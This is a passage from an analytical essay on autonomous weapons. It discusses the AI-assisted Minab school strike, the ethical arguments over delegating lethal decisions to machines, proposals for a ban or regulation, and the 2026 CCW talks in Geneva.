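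These drones show that machines can follow and hit a target without help, but not that they can choose one lawfully. A drone can succeed for months without that ability in the evacuated areas that suit Arkin's bounded morality. Enemies will also try to deceive it, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses the use of dummy targets against AI guidance. A drone that attacks a dummy tank is wasted, but one whose software mistakes a tractor for a tank may kill the driver.

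### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to the commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

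On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted responsibility. The school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were lawful targets, according to a legal analysis published by Just Security.

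Accounts of what caused the school strike have changed over the year. In March, American officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as military, although it had been a school since at least 2016, according to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the listing, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out.

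A more damaging account emerged in July, when three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform displayed such alerts (reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review whose investigators blamed outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and an over-reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

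Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That need not contradict the investigators, because Maven may have worked as designed when it passed on an outdated database entry, and its users may have trusted the result and skipped the check. This explanation is still a guess, since the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

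A human seems to have made the decision to strike Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, insisted that people approved the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed so too. If they are right, Maven gave advice, people chose where to send the missiles, and this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. The strike is therefore not evidence that such weapons would kill more civilians than human soldiers do.

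Sharkey worried that the Harpy, acting on a database entry, could hit a school, and in Minab people acting on a database entry apparently hit one. Keeping a human in charge of the choice did not prevent this. Asaro had warned in 2012 that a person who approves targets from a list, without time or good information, may be no better than an automaton. Semafor reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, so the danger Asaro described is real.

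Arkin could argue instead that software that blocked every strike based on unverified intelligence might have stopped the Minab strike, when the people who received the warnings did not. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). But a coded ban on attacking schools would not have helped in Minab if the software had relied on the same database. Nine months after the strike, the public did not know who, if anyone, had been held accountable for the deaths, even though no robot was involved.

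### Whether delegating the decision is wrong in itself

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to a machine that never hit a school. Asaro bases this objection on the human rights to life and due process. He argues that a killing is arbitrary unless someone has considered whether it is justified, and that only a human can do this in the sense the law requires. He compares it to a trial, where no program, however accurate, should replace the judge, because a defendant is entitled to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate, who is also a responsible person, but not to a machine. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have it advise the soldier.

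The comparison with a trial is the weak part of the argument, because the law lets a soldier shoot an enemy combatant without asking whether that individual deserves to die. An artillery crew may never know whom its shells hit. Asaro's principle could also lead to deaths when jamming or lack of time prevents a human from acting on the machine's recommendations, since civilians might then be safer if the machine could act alone.

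Sparrow bases his argument on respect, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and direct our actions at him, not merely at a situation. When a robot picks its victim, nobody has decided that this particular person should die. Sparrow acknowledges that an officer who launches a cruise missile does not know her victims either, and that one could see a robot as simply her tool. He therefore relies on what the choice of tool expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no further suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a machine to kill in a similar way.

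Anderson and Waxman find the moral objection hard to argue with because it rests on a principle that people either accept or don't. They don't accept it. They judge a system, human or machine, by how reliably it behaves, and they expect people who have grown used to driverless cars and robot surgery to agree. Asaro replies that the principle has support in the laws of war, which already presuppose human judgement. The laws do presuppose it, but their drafters had only human fighters to write for, so this is weak evidence that they meant to exclude machines.

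Familiarity is also central to Simpson and Müller's reply. Nagel allowed that convention helps to settle what counts as an insult. Simpson and Müller expect people's horror of robots to fade as it did with other technologies, from artillery to supermarket self-checkouts. This prediction may be wrong, since people have known about poison gas for more than a century and most still find it abhorrent. Even if the horror did fade, that might show only that people had become used to something they should have refused.

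Simpson and Müller's argument about risk is harder to dismiss. They would allow robots only if an army with robots poses less risk to non-combatants than an all-human army, and as little risk as the technology permits. They compare the robots to a dam above a valley that floods. The dam might burst and drown the villagers, but if it makes drowning less likely overall, the villagers have reason to want it. Likewise, a family near the front would have reason to prefer the robots to frightened soldiers.

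Sparrow replies to such arguments that civilians who choose between two armies that both endanger them have hardly consented freely. That is true, but it does not make the more dangerous army the better choice for them. The risk argument is weaker for the enemy soldiers whom the robots hunt, because r₁ and r₂ measure only the danger to non-combatants. Asaro and Sparrow are also concerned with those soldiers, and fewer civilian deaths would not answer a complaint made on their behalf. Neither argument gives much reason to object to the Phalanx when it shoots down a missile.

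## Whether a treaty ban or regulation would work

A treaty that restrained only the countries that least needed restraining could be a mistake, even if Sharkey is right that machines should not choose human targets. Anderson and Waxman thought a ban would do roughly that. Arkin took a third position, which has moved closer to Sharkey's than their public debates suggest.

### What each side would forbid

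Sharkey wants a total ban on autonomous lethal targeting. Under it, no state could build or use a machine that picks out people and kills them without a human decision, however well the machine performed. Remotely piloted drones and guns that shoot down missiles would stay legal. Weapons that target crewed tanks are a harder case, because they select an object but will probably kill the people inside.

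Arkin (2015) debated Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Arkin supported a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until states agreed on definitions and researchers found out whether the weapons could reduce civilian deaths. If the weapons could not, he was "not averse to a ban". If they could, he would allow them only in wars between states, alongside soldiers, and for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea. Clearing rooms seems inconsistent with his aim of keeping robots away from civilians, since families shelter in rooms. Arkin also wanted research to continue during the moratorium, but did not say where research ends and development begins.

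In 2019 Arkin joined Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, two AI researchers who had campaigned for a ban, and four others in a proposal that *IEEE Spectrum* published as *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. They suggested a five-year, renewable moratorium on weapons that select and attack people on foot. It would not cover weapons aimed at vehicles or equipment, or research into reducing civilian harm, and states might exempt some defensive systems. The moratorium would forbid many of the same weapons as the ban Sharkey wants. Unlike a ban, it would expire after five years unless states renewed it.

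Anderson and Waxman would rely on the existing laws of war rather than add new prohibitions. They wanted the United States to insist that every country review new weapons under Article 36, with special scrutiny for those that select their own targets. Countries would then compare their standards and gradually come to share them. This plan depends on openness, and they urged Washington to resist its "natural impulses toward secrecy". Ten years later, in 2023, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was still saying little about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Few countries are known to carry out Article 36 reviews.

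### Where states could draw the line

Anderson and Waxman's first objection to a ban is that autonomy arrives "one small automated step at a time", so there is no obvious point at which to prohibit it. They illustrate this with a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first an operator decides whether it shoots. In the next version the operator can only veto an attack the robot has started. Later the robot fires by itself and refers the decision to a higher authority only when the expected collateral damage is above a set level.

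Sharkey tried to draw the missing line in *Staying in the loop*, a 2016 book chapter that sorts human control into five levels. The lawyers' scout robot could operate at any of the five (the details in the right-hand column are invented).

| Level | Who does what | The scout robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates over the target before every attack | A soldier studies a figure at a window on the video feed and decides whether to fire |
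| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | The screen marks four possible gunmen and the soldier picks one |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | The robot aims at one figure and holds fire until the soldier presses a button |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | The robot fires after ten seconds unless the soldier stops it |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks with no person involved | The robot fires |

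Sharkey accepts level 1. He accepts level 2 only if the soldier has the time and information to think about each of the four figures. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, people's tendency to approve what a computer suggests without looking for evidence against it. The Pentagon's definition draws the line one level later, treating the robot as semi-autonomous at level 3 and autonomous at level 4. Arkin wrote in 2015 that designers could ensure meaningful human control with "runtime human overrides", which sounds like level 4. He added that meaningful human control was "something everyone wants", a claim that is more plausible when the level of control is left unspecified.

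States can draw a line even though autonomy increases gradually, just as they can set a speed limit even though a car's speed varies smoothly. But they have to agree where to put the line. People apparently approved the strike on the school in Minab, which puts it at level 2 or 3, so a treaty that applied only from level 4 up would not have covered it.

Governments have made some progress on definitions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts agreed on this only provisionally, on the condition that no part of the text had consensus until the whole did. They adopted their final report in September 2026. An analysis published in October on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing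 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), was subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" A definition settles only which weapons the talks are about, so states would still have to decide which of them to prohibit.

### Who would join, and who would comply

Anderson and Waxman's second objection was that the countries most likely to build these weapons would stay out of a treaty, so it would disarm only scrupulous countries. They expected others to sell crude, unlawful systems, and defending against those might require machines that react faster than people can. They also thought the United States could not have stopped the spread of drones by declining to build them.

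Under a ban limited to human targets, countries that joined could still build autonomous defences against hostile drones and missiles, so they would not be helpless against a state that stayed out. They would give up autonomous weapons for attacking that state's infantry. Whether that matters depends on how much better such weapons are than remotely controlled ones, and they may be a lot better where jamming is heavy, as in Ukraine. Supporters of a ban also argue that a treaty puts pressure on countries outside it by making a weapon shameful to use and harder to sell. Such pressure did not stop the United States, which never joined the landmine treaty, from approving the transfer of anti-personnel mines in November 2024 to Ukraine, which was a member.

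The third objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. The cameras, chips and software in an autonomous weapon also have civilian uses, so a treaty could not ban them outright. It could ban their use in autonomous weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of industrial chemicals as weapons. But inspectors can visit a chemical plant to check how chemicals are being used. They would learn much less from inspecting the scout robot, because a software change might be enough to move it from level 3 to level 5.

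Two members of ICRAC, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a way round this in 2013. States would keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and lodge a cryptographic code computed from it. If someone later suspected a violation, inspectors could ask for the record and use the code to check that nobody had altered it. This could catch a government that faked its records afterwards, but it would not catch one that refused to hand them over, and a government at war would have many reasons to refuse.

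Finally, Anderson and Waxman say that a ban on development would forfeit weapons that might spare civilians. This objection is stronger against a permanent ban on all autonomous weapons than against the 2019 moratorium, which would let research continue. Sharkey's ban is permanent but exempts missile defence, where the humanitarian case for autonomy is easiest to make. It would still forfeit weapons that could spare civilians if machines one day chose human targets more carefully than people could and no operator was able to intervene. Sharkey has to accept that loss or argue that this situation will never arise.

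Anderson and Waxman published a chapter on the subject in the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* in 2017. Their 2013 paper was largely advice to the US government, while the chapter is more of a guide to the debate and gives more space to the case for a ban. They still concluded that a categorical ban was legally and morally unjustified, and that states should judge each weapon under existing law.

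### What earlier bans achieved

Campaigners for a treaty often cite the earlier bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited them again before the 2026 conference, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The laser ban is the closest parallel, because states adopted it in 1995, as a protocol to the CCW, before any army had used such lasers widely. It also shows how to write a rule for a technology with other uses. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but does not cover range-finders and target designators, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. But armies gave up little by accepting it, since they had other ways to disable a soldier. It may also be too late to act early on autonomous weapons. The same ICRC paper describes them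 as "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) are more cautious, saying there have been a few deployments in conflict zones of armed drones that can strike targets independently, but no widespread rollout.

The treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) banned weapons that armies already owned and valued. In both cases, a group of governments became frustrated with the CCW's consensus rule and negotiated a treaty outside it. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but more than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty and more than 110 joined the cluster munitions treaty, and many destroyed their stockpiles.

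In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats.

Most of the countries that joined the two treaties remain members, so the loss in membership is small. But the governments that left had given up mines when they felt safe and wanted them back once they felt threatened, as a sceptic of disarmament treaties would predict. They would have a similar reason to leave a ban on autonomous weapons, or never to join, because drones that keep working when their signals are jammed could also help to stop an invasion. Sharkey can still cite the two treaties as proof that a ban can win wide support without the great powers, but they are now much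 weaker evidence that countries facing a stronger neighbour will keep to a ban.

### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, thinks autonomous weapons are already illegal. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), she argues that programmers cannot know what a learning system will do once an army deploys it, and so cannot know whether it will respect the right to life or the rules on the use of force. She had argued earlier that a human must make the decision to kill, close to the time of the killing. On this view, a treaty would state the existing prohibition openly and warn people of the danger, without changing the law.

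Anderson and Waxman also start from existing law but reach the opposite conclusion, because they think many autonomous weapons could pass a legal review. O'Connell's point about unpredictability is strong against a weapon that keeps learning after its release, weaker against one that runs frozen, tested software, and weaker still against the Phalanx. If governments do not accept that the law already forbids these weapons, they are unlikely to sign a treaty affirming that it does.

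The two-tier approach tries to overcome this by banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The ICRC's version, proposed in 2021, would prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, as well as any that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits of time and area, in places without civilians, and under the supervision of someone able to switch them off.

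Under these rules a navy could keep its Phalanx. An army could not launch the radar-seeking Harpy towards a town, but might use it briefly over empty desert. The scout robot would be illegal at levels 4 and 5. The ban on targeting people is close to the one Sharkey advocates. The limits on time and place resemble both the hard rules that Anderson and Waxman expected for early systems and Arkin's insistence on narrow missions. But all three of Arkin's examples of such missions involve attacking people, so the ICRC would prohibit them.

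Some governments prefer a weaker version whose first tier covers only weapons that could never comply with the laws of war. Anderson and Waxman could accept this, because such weapons are already illegal. Much of the diplomacy described below was about which version, if either, states would agree to.

### Geneva, November 2026

After the 2014 debate, CCW members held two more years of informal meetings and then set up a formal expert group, which first met in 2017. The group produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 CCW members told it to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support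 elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the American terms "appropriate" and "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control". In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) judged that the elements captured much of the discussion but that a binding instrument would need several more. According to a UN transcript, the experts' chair later told a preparatory committee that they had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September.

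Seven member countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject.

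On the conference's first day, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules (Le Poidevin 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Science Diplomat gave the same figure for states that supported one or were open to it, so firm support may have been lower.

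*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" replaced the protocol, though nobody seemed sure what the new term meant. By about two on Saturday morning the text had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text but is much more specific about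 Russia.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". He told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). That sounds like the weaker version of the two tiers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

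States hope to have a text by 2028. They have not decided whether it will be binding, whether it will prohibit any weapon, or what level of human control it will require, and any of the convention's 128 members can block each of those decisions. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out a way to avoid part of this problem. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the members, at least 65, can have a negotiating conference convened. If most of the 98 are members and stand by what they said, there are enough of them to do this, but they might face the same argument over consensus when the conference came to adopt a protocol. The alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties did, and accept that Russia and the United States would probably not join.

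Anderson and Waxman's prediction about reluctant states has held up well, although they had hoped their own government would lead the work on common standards, and it was one of the two that resisted. The Geneva talks did not fully test the prediction, because one country could block 127 others, and a treaty among willing states might have achieved a different result. Their doubts about drawing a line look weaker now that experts from rival powers have adopted a common text, although a hedged one. The shared standards they wanted instead of a ban have been slow to come. In 2013 they warned against both an unrealistic ban and a world with "few or no constraints at all", and thirteen years later states are closer to the second.
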